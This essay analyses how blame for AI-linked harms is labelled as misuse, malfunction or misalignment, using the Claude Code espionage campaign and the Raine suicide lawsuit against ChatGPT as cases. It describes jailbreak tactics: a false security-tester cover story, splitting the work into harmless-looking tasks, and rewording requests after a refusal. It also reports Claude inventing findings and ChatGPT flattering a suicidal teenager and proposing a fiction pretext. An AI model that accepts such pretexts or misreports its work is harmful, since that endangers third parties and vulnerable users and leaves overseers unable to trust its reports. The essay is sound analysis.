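# Who caused the harm, the user or the model? Disputed AI cases in espionage, suicide, delusion and attack planning

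## What do misuse, malfunction and misalignment mean, and why can one harm fit all three?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer written requests in ordinary language. Some also work as agents, using software tools to search, write code and run it over many steps. In a number of reported cases, people were seriously harmed, or seriously harmed others, after using these systems. In 2025 attackers ran an espionage campaign through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide. Some users have come out of long conversations with false beliefs that they and the chatbot had taken turns reinforcing. This is often called a "delusional spiral", a term that describes the exchange and is not a diagnosis. Some people who carried out shootings had consulted ChatGPT beforehand.

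In each of these cases, a person and an AI system both contributed to the harm, and people disagree about which to blame. Often they argue over a label, meaning the category the case belongs in. A company may call the case misuse, while the family blames a defective product and a researcher calls it misalignment. Attribution is a separate judgement of how much the person and the AI system each contributed to the harm. Someone can accept the label "misuse" and still think the model contributed a lot.

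### The three labels

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose. Malfunction is harm that happens because the system fails to behave as its developer intended, whatever the reason. Misalignment is a malfunction that comes from what training taught the model to do. If a content filter crashes and lets a dangerous answer through, that is a malfunction but not misalignment, because the fault is in ordinary software.

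Definitions of misuse differ on whether the user must intend harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) limits the term to cases where a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) also counts accidental misuse, and cites the draft EU AI Act's notion of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A lonely user who treats a programming assistant as a therapist has no harmful aim, so the narrower definition excludes the case. The wider one may include it, but calling the misuse foreseeable also draws attention back to the developer, who could have prepared for it.

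Misalignment has a broad and a narrow sense, and much confusion comes from switching between them. The broad sense covers any learned tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that these could be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. They call an early version of a leading chatbot misaligned because it told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them, which nobody had intended.

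Shah and colleagues' more exact test counts a model's behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason lies in the model or its training process, so the system could in principle predict it, even if the model cannot put it into words. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's good, counts as misalignment under this test. It may arise because the people who rated answers during training gave higher marks to those that matched their own views.

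In the narrow sense, a misaligned model pursues aims of its own. The extreme case is what Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system knows that its long-term goal differs from the one its developers want and deliberately disempowers people to achieve its own. They wrote in 2025 that experiments had already shown models learning the wrong goals, but that they had not yet seen this produce long-term goals. So a researcher who calls a chatbot misaligned because it flattered a deluded user is making a claim about how it was trained, without implying that it wanted anything from the user.

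### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

All of these definitions depend on what the developer intended, which is harder to establish for a chatbot than for a simple appliance because nobody writes a chatbot's answers in advance. Bengio and colleagues describe two stages of training. Developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, from which it learns patterns. They then refine it with selected examples and with feedback, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. A chatbot's refusals and much of its tone come from this second stage. The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web access, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. After release, the company can monitor use, review accounts and ban people.

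A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful use of a model. A jailbreak is a way of wording or framing requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards have improved but that users can still sometimes get round them. They add that developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour or show in advance that a particular failure will not occur.

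Two kinds of document define "intended" more precisely. Behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are a developer's published account of how its model should act. Terms of use are the conditions a person accepts in return for access. "The model failed" then means that an output broke the behaviour rules, and "the user broke the rules" means that the person broke the terms of use. The two claims can be checked separately, and both or neither may be true of the same conversation. If a permitted request led to a permitted answer and someone was still harmed, the complaint has to be about the rules and terms themselves, and so against the company that wrote them.

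But published rules are imperfect evidence of what a developer intended. They have gaps, and a company's training may reward behaviour that conflicts with them. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products that developers had optimised for user engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence. Such a product may do what its developers tuned it to do and still violate a written promise to look after users' wellbeing. Whether that counts as a malfunction depends on whether one takes the tuning or the promise as the developer's intention.

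### Where the division comes from

People were already sorting AI harms into misuse and something like malfunction before the current chatbots existed. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this as the prevailing approach in the field. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, and accident risks come from systems that behave in unintended ways. They objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which includes the incentives and surroundings that made the last step likely.

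Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. No one had misused the car, and its vision system had worked. Once investigators looked at why the brake was off, the crash no longer fit the label of a plain technical accident.

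Zwetsloot and Dafoe link each perspective to a question about what would have happened under different conditions. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse asks whether the harm would have been less likely if the malicious person had lacked access or had different motives. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents asks whether it would have been less likely with a more careful or competent engineer. The structural perspective applies when changing any one person's behaviour would have left the risk much the same.

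Bengio and colleagues still use the usual grouping in 2026, dividing risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They place misalignment under malfunctions, in a section on loss of control. They warn that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and their own chapters overlap. The chapter on malfunctions includes inputs that malicious people craft to evade safeguards, although crafting them is also misuse. Cases of suicide or psychosis in the context of chatbot use appear under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy. Yet the section on manipulation, in the chapter on malicious use, covers products that unintentionally reinforce users' harmful beliefs or encourage them to do dangerous things.

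Other schemes use different criteria. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent, and add mistakes and structural risks as further categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, and notes that in misuse the system may work exactly as designed. Both allow for risks that combine categories. These schemes are meant to help people choose precautions before anything has happened. Overlap causes little trouble for that purpose, because a developer can take both sets of precautions against a danger that fits two categories. Courts and newspapers may use the same terms after a death to settle who was at fault, but the schemes were not designed for that.

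### One conversation, three labels

An invented case shows the difficulty. A court has ordered a man to stay away from his former partner, who has moved. He asks a chatbot to help him find her, and it refuses. The next day he says he is a process server, someone who delivers court papers, and needs to locate a witness. This time the model works out her address from details he supplies. Two messages later he calls the witness "my ex" and asks which evenings she is likely to be at home, and the model answers. He goes to the house and injures her. The company's terms of use forbid stalking, and its behaviour rules bar the model from helping anyone locate a private person who may not want to be found.

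This is misuse on any definition, because the man lied, meant harm and broke the terms. It is also a malfunction, because the behaviour rules excluded the answer and the model, which had refused the plain request, gave it in response to a simple pretext. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Here the system did what the user intended but not what the developer intended.

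The case for misalignment is that the model went on helping after the words "my ex" had given it strong evidence against the pretext. If training had rewarded helpful answers to anyone with a respectable-sounding reason, the cause would lie in the training, and the broad sense of misalignment would apply. The narrow sense does not apply, since nothing suggests that the model had any aim of its own concerning the woman. One could say that it was too well aligned with the man. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) see a similar tension in future, far more capable systems, and argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

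Changing a detail of the case can remove a label. If the words "my ex" were absent and the lie were good enough to deceive a careful person, the harm would depend on facts the model never had. Shah and colleagues would call that an extrinsic reason and classify the model's part as a mistake, as in their example of a system that tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. If the man really is a process server, and a violent relative of the woman follows him to the house, he has not misused the chatbot in the strict sense, though its answer still broke the company's rules. If those rules had allowed such searches, and the developer had trained the model accordingly, the model would have done what its developer intended. Neither malfunction nor misalignment with the developer's intentions would then apply, and the remaining complaint would be about the developer's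 choice to allow the searches.

Misuse depends on the man's purpose, malfunction on the developer's intention and misalignment on the effect of training, so proving one does not refute the others. None of them establishes who caused the harm. The man's decision was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The chatbot's answer was also a but-for cause if he would not have found the address some other way, but nobody can observe whether he would have. A lawyer for the company might add that his free choice to attack was a superseding cause, a later act that can relieve an earlier contributor of legal liability.

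### Who contributes, and who applies the labels

In the invented case, the developer contributed along with the user and the model, through how it trained the model, the rules and safeguards it set, and its decision to release the product. If the company had switched off a filter that would have caught the second message because false alarms annoyed paying customers, the case would resemble the Uber crash. Third parties can matter too, such as another firm that built its own product on the model, someone who directed the user, or people nearby who saw warning signs. A model cannot pay damages or go to prison, so in practice people who say "the model did it" are mostly accusing the company behind it.

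The people who choose a label have decisions of their own to make, and something at stake in them.

| Who applies the label | What they have to decide | What hangs on it for them |
|---|---|---|
| Company | How to explain the incident and what to change | "Misuse" puts the cause outside the product and may limit liability, but invites the question why the safeguards did not hold |
| Claimant (an injured person or a family) | Whom to sue, and for what | Compensation from the company requires a fault in its product or its conduct |
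| Police and prosecutors | Whether someone committed a crime | A criminal case usually needs a human suspect, and chat records can help to prove intent |
| Court | Who is liable | The decision has to fit existing legal categories and may bind or guide later cases |
| Incident database | Which categories to enter | Records are useful only if they are comparable, which favours fixed categories over mixed causes |
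| Researcher | Which mechanism produced the harm | A case is worth more to a study if it shows the mechanism under study |

A party's stake in whether a harm is called misuse, malfunction or misalignment is a reason to check its label against the evidence, but does not make the label false. The evidence may be thin. *The AI risk repository* (2024) compiles risks from earlier publications, and the descriptions of those risks often left intent ambiguous or did not mention it. Databases that classify by intent have the same problem.

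People also disagree about how much blame a given word carries. In the discussion under an online post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, one side took "accident" to exclude negligence. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that when a company deploys a product, the word sounds to him much more like an accusation. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. A company that admits to a malfunction may therefore accept more blame than it wants to, whereas reporting misuse puts the blame on someone outside the company. Companies also often choose the first label, because they hold the account records and can publish their version before anyone else has seen the evidence.

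## Was the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code only misuse?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, was using the agent to break into company and government computer systems. Anthropic published its findings that November in a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter announcement with the same title (2025). Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies how its models could help with hacking and other dangerous work, gave further details in sworn testimony on 17 December. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Nearly all the public detail about the campaign therefore comes from Anthropic.

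The operators misused Claude Code: they lied, meant harm and broke Anthropic's terms. The company's critics mostly argue about other things, such as how much the agent did by itself and whether outsiders can check Anthropic's account. But that account also raises the question of whether the agent was partly at fault, because it kept working on tasks that fit the operators' cover story poorly.

### What the operators did and what the agent did

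The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators had built a software framework around Claude Code that handed out tasks to many copies of Claude and collected the results. It connected the copies to ordinary security tools, most of them free and also popular with legitimate testers. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators posed as a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Organisations pay such firms to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, so a request like this is not suspicious in itself. The operators also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

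In the full report, Anthropic describes the division of labour stage by stage.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Very little | Chose the targets and supplied the cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for possible weaknesses | Started the work |
| Break-in | Found a usable weakness, wrote and tested code to exploit it, then used the code to get in | Approved the move from looking to breaking in |
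| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on further systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Made the final decision on what to take |
| Records | Documented the attack as it went along | Apparently passed lasting access on to other teams |

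One of Anthropic's automatic detection systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

In its full report, Anthropic says the AI carried out about 80 to 90% of all "tactical work" independently, while people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". This is narrower than the best-known claim about the campaign, that AI did 80 to 90% of it. Tactical work means carrying out the individual steps of an attack. People kept the strategic decisions, which included choosing the targets, approving the break-in and deciding what to steal. Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the pace of the activity and the number and pattern of requests, and did not publish a count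 of tasks.

The figure's meaning changed as the company repeated it. In the announcement, Anthropic writes that AI performed 80 to 90% "of the campaign", with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had automated 80 to 90% of the work that previously needed people. In his written statement, he applied the figure to the campaign's tasks. A share of the campaign would include the strategic decisions, which "tactical work" excludes. A share of the work that used to need people would leave out whatever hackers' ordinary tools had already automated. A count of tasks gives choosing a victim the same weight as running a routine scan.

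The figure does not seem to be a share of time either. In one of Anthropic's two timed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If longer runs had longer reviews, the human share of the time was between 3 and 5%, well under the 10 to 20% that Anthropic reports. Perhaps people spent the rest of their effort on work that the examples omit, such as choosing targets or checking results. Building the framework, running the accounts and maintaining the network that hid them also took human work, and it is unclear whether the estimate includes any of it.

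Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it changed the outcome. Graham preliminarily estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. A state-sponsored group could presumably have found ten hackers, so Claude may not have been a but-for cause of any single intrusion, even if the group could not have run so many at once without it.

Anthropic's main evidence for autonomy is speed. It first announced a rate of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request. But a fixed script that calls a model repeatedly would produce the same rate, so speed alone does not show how much the model was deciding.

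Anthropic also called the campaign an escalation from the hacking described in its August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), because people were still directing the work in the earlier operations. Yet it had written that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions" in an extortion case from that summer, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). These decisions included which data to steal and how to word the demands. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did more of the work but had less freedom to choose what to steal, because people kept the final say over the data.

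### Errors in the agent's own reports

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that turned out not to work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported.

Claude could work for hours without help, but because of these errors the operators could not rely on its results until a person had checked them. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It gives no error rate, so there is no way to tell how much of the 80 to 90% of the work Claude did was useful to the attackers.

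Claude's false reports are the clearest malfunction in the case, because neither Anthropic nor the attackers wanted them. Unlike most malfunctions, they probably reduced the harm by wasting the attackers' time. A critic who blames Anthropic for a malfunction must therefore mean the fact that Claude took part at all.

### Why Anthropic calls it misuse

Anthropic calls the campaign misuse by a state-sponsored group. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had "maliciously misused Claude", and stressed that nobody had broken into Anthropic or altered Claude's code. As evidence, he cited that the operators lied to Claude about the work, spread it over many accounts and sent their traffic through a private network that concealed its origin. This effort to hide suggests they knew Anthropic would stop them.

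The campaign meets even Shah and colleagues' narrow definition of misuse, which requires harmful intent. Most of the later criticism doesn't change that classification. The campaign would still be misuse if the operators were ordinary criminals with no link to China, or if Claude did a fifth of the work instead of four fifths.

Republican members of the House Committee on Homeland Security called the campaign an "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" cyber operation by the People's Republic of China in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). This description is more cautious about the AI's role than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated". At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner described the campaign as a Chinese government attack on the United States, although Graham's written statement described the targets as systems of foreign governments and global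 companies.

### Did the safeguards fail?

Claude's trained refusals failed first, when it accepted the cover story. The automatic detection worked, but only after the campaign was under way. Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken about two weeks, adding that, to a layperson, a request to find weaknesses in a system seemed like something that should be flagged at once. Graham answered that the attackers had disguised their origin, broken the attack into parts that looked benign and deceived the model.

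The drawback of Magaziner's suggestion is that defenders send the same requests. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, pointed out at the same hearing that the tools that find weaknesses for attackers can also find them for people who want to fix them. A filter that blocked every such request would mostly stop legitimate work. But a company could flag the requests without blocking them, and ask heavy users to prove that the systems' owners had agreed to the tests. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the company had anything like this in place.

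After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers, the automatic filters that look for signs of hacking. This suggests the earlier classifiers had missed something, but it does not prove they were weak through carelessness. It is hard to say whether two weeks was slow, because there is no agreed standard for how quickly an AI company should catch a well-funded group that is trying to hide.

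In the full report, Anthropic also explains why it continues to develop and release models that people can misuse on this scale. It says that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its own investigators used Claude to analyse the campaign. This reasoning affects whether Claude's help counts as a malfunction. If Anthropic wants Claude to help security testers and does not ask them for proof, then helping someone who plausibly claims to be a tester is close to what it intended. Claude's help with the first few tasks may therefore not have been a malfunction, and anyone who objects to it would be objecting to Anthropic's policy. The malfunction would begin when the work stopped looking like a test.

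### Does deception excuse the agent?

Saying that the operators deceived Claude means only that Claude acted on a false description of its task. If it could not have known better, its part was a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. Anthropic's account partly supports this, since Anthropic writes that each task looked legitimate in isolation and that Claude lacked the wider malicious context.

Other passages in the full report are harder to reconcile with that. Claude kept track of operations over several days, created a hidden account for getting back into a system, sorted stolen material by intelligence value and kept a running record of the whole attack. A locksmith may be blameless if he opens a house for a man who claims to have lost his key, but not if he goes on to sort the jewellery by resale value at the man's request. Some copies of Claude seem to have been in a similar position.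 However, "intelligence value" may be Anthropic's phrase rather than the operators', who could have described the sorting to Claude in more innocent terms. Outsiders cannot tell without the transcripts.

It is also unclear whether any copy of Claude saw the overall plan. Anthropic writes that the framework used Claude to break complex attacks into separate tasks, and a copy doing that would have seen much of the plan. A paragraph later, it describes Claude as carrying out individual actions while the framework's own logic kept track of the attack, which would mean that ordinary software held the plan. Graham's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security fits the second description better. He said the attackers used many accounts, each with a separate instance of the model working on parts of the attacks against different targets.

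Whether the agent "could have noticed" therefore depends on whether the evidence was in one session or spread across accounts. If one session contained enough to contradict the cover story, the model failed to act on it, and deception is a poor excuse from that point on. If the pattern appeared only across accounts, the deception excuses the model, because separate copies of Claude do not share what they process and none could have seen it. Anthropic could compare accounts, and its monitoring exists partly for that purpose, so the company still has to explain why its monitoring took as long as it did.

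The lie is not well documented. In its announcement, Anthropic says the attackers told Claude that it was an employee of a security firm, but in the full report it says the attackers claimed to be the employees themselves. The first version gives Claude a role to play, while the second is a claim about the users that Claude had no obvious way to check. Graham said the attackers used the false story "in some instances", so it is unclear what persuaded Claude in the others. A careful human tester would want to see written permission from each system's owner, but Anthropic does not say whether Claude asked for it or whether the attackers forged it.

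The label of malfunction still applies alongside misuse, because Claude broke into organisations that had not agreed to a test, and Anthropic had not intended that. Calling it misalignment in the broad sense would require evidence that training had taught Claude to accept thin pretexts or to keep going once it had started, and nothing published settles whether it had. The narrow sense has no support, because Claude was pursuing the operators' aims and stopped for their approval at the main decision points. The case would be harder to classify if an agent did the same things without a hostile user.

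### What outside experts doubted

Several security specialists did not believe that the agent had been so autonomous. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he could not accept that attackers were getting models to do things nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that he also asked why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. His question treats 90% as the rate at which Claude complied, but Anthropic's figure was for the share of the work Claude did. Anthropic published no compliance rate, so his underlying question of how often Claude refused these operators remains unanswered.

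Other researchers accepted that AI speeds up some parts of hacking but, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, had found that agents could not yet perform tasks with many steps without human input. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had not invented anything new. Anthropic agrees about the techniques, and Graham told Congress that the campaign applied existing methods at scale. Doubts about agents' abilities were already weakening that December, when Michael Coates, a former security chief who now invests in security companies, told the same hearing about Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human testers on a live network. That research makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it is not evidence of what happened in this campaign.

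Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, as Beaumont pointed out in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. These are traces, such as network addresses, that let others check whether the same attacker has been in their systems, and companies that report an attack usually publish them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Graham later testified that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and shared them with partners, including other AI companies. If so, some defenders got help. The public still cannot independently confirm the campaign, especially since Anthropic did not name the victims.

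Anthropic's report also gave no evidence for blaming China. Graham supplied some in his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He cited technical evidence from the network that the attackers used to hide, a target list that matched the Chinese state's known interests, and operators who kept Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking. The working hours are weak evidence of state sponsorship, since a criminal group in China would keep them too, and an impostor could imitate them. The network evidence may be stronger, but Anthropic has not described it in enough detail for others to judge. If the operation did stop for lunch breaks, it still depended on human operators.

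Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, told Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit established companies, were manipulating him. These critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating what its product did, although a company reporting misuse would normally gain by playing it down. Anthropic did stand to gain, because an account of a powerful agent in Chinese hands supported the policies that Graham recommended at the hearing, including government testing of models and limits on China's access to advanced chips. This interest is a good reason to want the evidence published, but it does not show that the account is false.

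### What Anthropic changed, and how it labels later cases

Besides improving its classifiers, Anthropic said it was building systems to detect autonomous attacks early and developing ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. Such investigations could help reveal the pattern that no single copy of Claude could have detected. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and updated its detection again. It concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished more by how they organise the AI's work than by their technical skill.

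Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) still classes comparable cases as misuse, but it describes the agent's part more precisely by placing operations on a scale of autonomy. At the low end, people used Claude in conversation to help write malicious software. In the middle, they had it carry out operations while a person chose each target. At the high end, groups of agents broke into several victims' systems and stole data for hours or days with little supervision. The GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic now attributes to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, belongs between the last two, since people still approved each major step.

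Single operators now run campaigns of this kind. One French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude to break into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. The activist paid nothing, using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so customers who had left their keys exposed also contributed. A group that included two Chinese undergraduates, GTG-10007, had thirteen agents collecting material on a schedule without supervision. For several cases, Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which critics had said were missing in 2025.

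Anthropic warns in the same report that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. A high autonomy figure, such as the 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, is therefore a poor guide to how serious an operation was, and does not by itself shift blame from the operators to the model.

The word "deceived" fits some of the 2026 cases even less well than it fits GTG-1002. When an operator building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia asked for help with a fabricated dossier, Claude identified it as political defamation material and refused. The operator then negotiated milder wording and went on building towards the same capability. In the Central African Republic, someone running a Russian propaganda operation had Claude score radio staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled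 it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. Anthropic counts both cases as misuse, which the operators' intentions justify. But Claude had already identified the problem in both, and changing the wording was enough for the work to continue.

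## When a user dies after long conversations with a chatbot, is that misuse or a failed product?

The people behind the espionage campaign used Claude to harm others. Blame is harder to place when the user dies. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They blame his death on defects in ChatGPT, while OpenAI says he misused it. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, which the public has seen only in part.

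### The family's account

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that their son Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Late that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and empty, and in December he wrote that knowing he could end his life was calming. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts. The family alleges that from January it gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes while also suggesting that he seek help.

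In March and early April, Adam told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts. It replied with sympathy and sometimes advised him to get medical attention, but the conversations continued. His parents quote a reply calling it "wise", for the time being, not to open up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. It later offered to help him write a note to his parents, and on his last night it answered questions about his preparations.

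The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It stored personal details, wrote as if it had feelings, flattered users and prompted them to keep talking. They allege that OpenAI chose these features to make people depend on the product, and that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch the model a day before a Google event. OpenAI has said that holding people's attention is not its goal.

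The family's lawyers write that the death "was not a glitch". They say that the chatbot behaved as OpenAI designed it to, and that the design was dangerous.

The family cites changes in OpenAI's behaviour rules as evidence. From 2022, the rules listed self-harm among the content ChatGPT should refuse. In May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, according to the family, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead. But the 2022 rule, as the family's lawyers reproduce it, covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and may not have covered a person saying he felt suicidal. The 2024 rules also prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. So ChatGPT followed the rules by staying in the conversation, but if the family's excerpts are accurate,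 it broke them by helping with preparations for the suicide.

### What the message counts measure

The family's lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They also say OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

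The six-to-one ratio is not enough to show that ChatGPT kept bringing up suicide, because a chatbot usually writes much longer messages than a teenager does, and a reply that names a suicide crisis line presumably counts as a mention. By the family's own chronology, Adam raised the subject first. To find out who led, someone would have to read the exchanges and mark who took each one further. The lawyers give at least one example of ChatGPT doing so, when it gave Adam dangerous information he had not asked for.

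The flags are better evidence, because they help show what OpenAI could have known. The lawyers say that the company's systems tracked Adam's crisis in real time but never stopped a conversation. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI did not run one. The system also rated the last picture Adam sent, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk. The family is describing two failures, one in which OpenAI did not act on correct warnings and another in which its system gave no warning.

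### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in a court filing on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the sentence that drew most attention. "To the extent that any 'cause'" could be found, the lawyers wrote, the harm came wholly or partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. This is a fallback argument in case the court rejects OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused the death.

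OpenAI said Adam breached its terms of use by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, using it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safeguards, according to Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death*. The company also pointed to a help page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers without checking them, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports.

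According to the insurance publication Carrier Management, OpenAI's lawyers also said in the filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he turned to had ignored his cries for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

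### Can someone in crisis misuse a chatbot?

If misuse means breaking the terms of use, Adam misused ChatGPT. Some of his requests may also meet Shah and colleagues' narrow definition, which requires an intent to cause harm. But in ordinary speech, misuse suggests that someone chose a wrong purpose and should be held responsible for it, which poorly describes a 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis. His purpose also wasn't settled. According to his family, on one day in March he reported a suicide attempt and a few hours later wrote that he wanted someone to stop him.

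The rule he broke, against using ChatGPT for self-harm, also differs from Anthropic's ban on hacking because it protects the user himself rather than other people. A user who breaks it is showing that he needs the protection. A builder who puts up a sign telling children to keep out of a site still has to fence it, because the sign shows that he expects them to come.

"Unforeseeable" is the hardest word in OpenAI's list to defend. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, says the company had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it must have foreseen requests for them. OpenAI could reply that it did not foresee how Adam would get round the refusals.

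The missing parental consent is a weaker point. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state alleges that until August 2026 any child over 13 could open an account without confirming that a parent had agreed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). If that is true, OpenAI is relying on a condition it did not check. Consent might still have mattered, since parents who know about an account can ask about it. But ChatGPT had no parental controls until September 2025, five months after Adam died.

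### Who suggested the pretext?

OpenAI has a better argument where Adam lied to get past a refusal. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. The family's own excerpts include an example, in which ChatGPT responded to a question with crisis resources, then answered it after Adam said he was working on a fictional character.

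But the *First Amended Complaint* shows that ChatGPT had suggested this explanation itself. Shortly before, it had told Adam that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was there for him too if his reasons were personal. The complaint says that this taught him how to get round the safeguards. That may be too strong, since a teenager could think of the same excuse unaided. The offer matters more as evidence of the information the model had. Adam had already told it that he was suicidal, and it had raised the possibility that he was asking about himself, yet it accepted the writing explanation as soon as he gave it. In the espionage case, by contrast, nothing published suggests that Claude proposed the attackers' cover story.

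The family also alleges that OpenAI instructed the model, in its rules, to assume users had the best intentions and not to ask them to clarify what they meant. If that is right, ChatGPT was partly following instructions when it accepted the fiction, and the complaint is about the rules.

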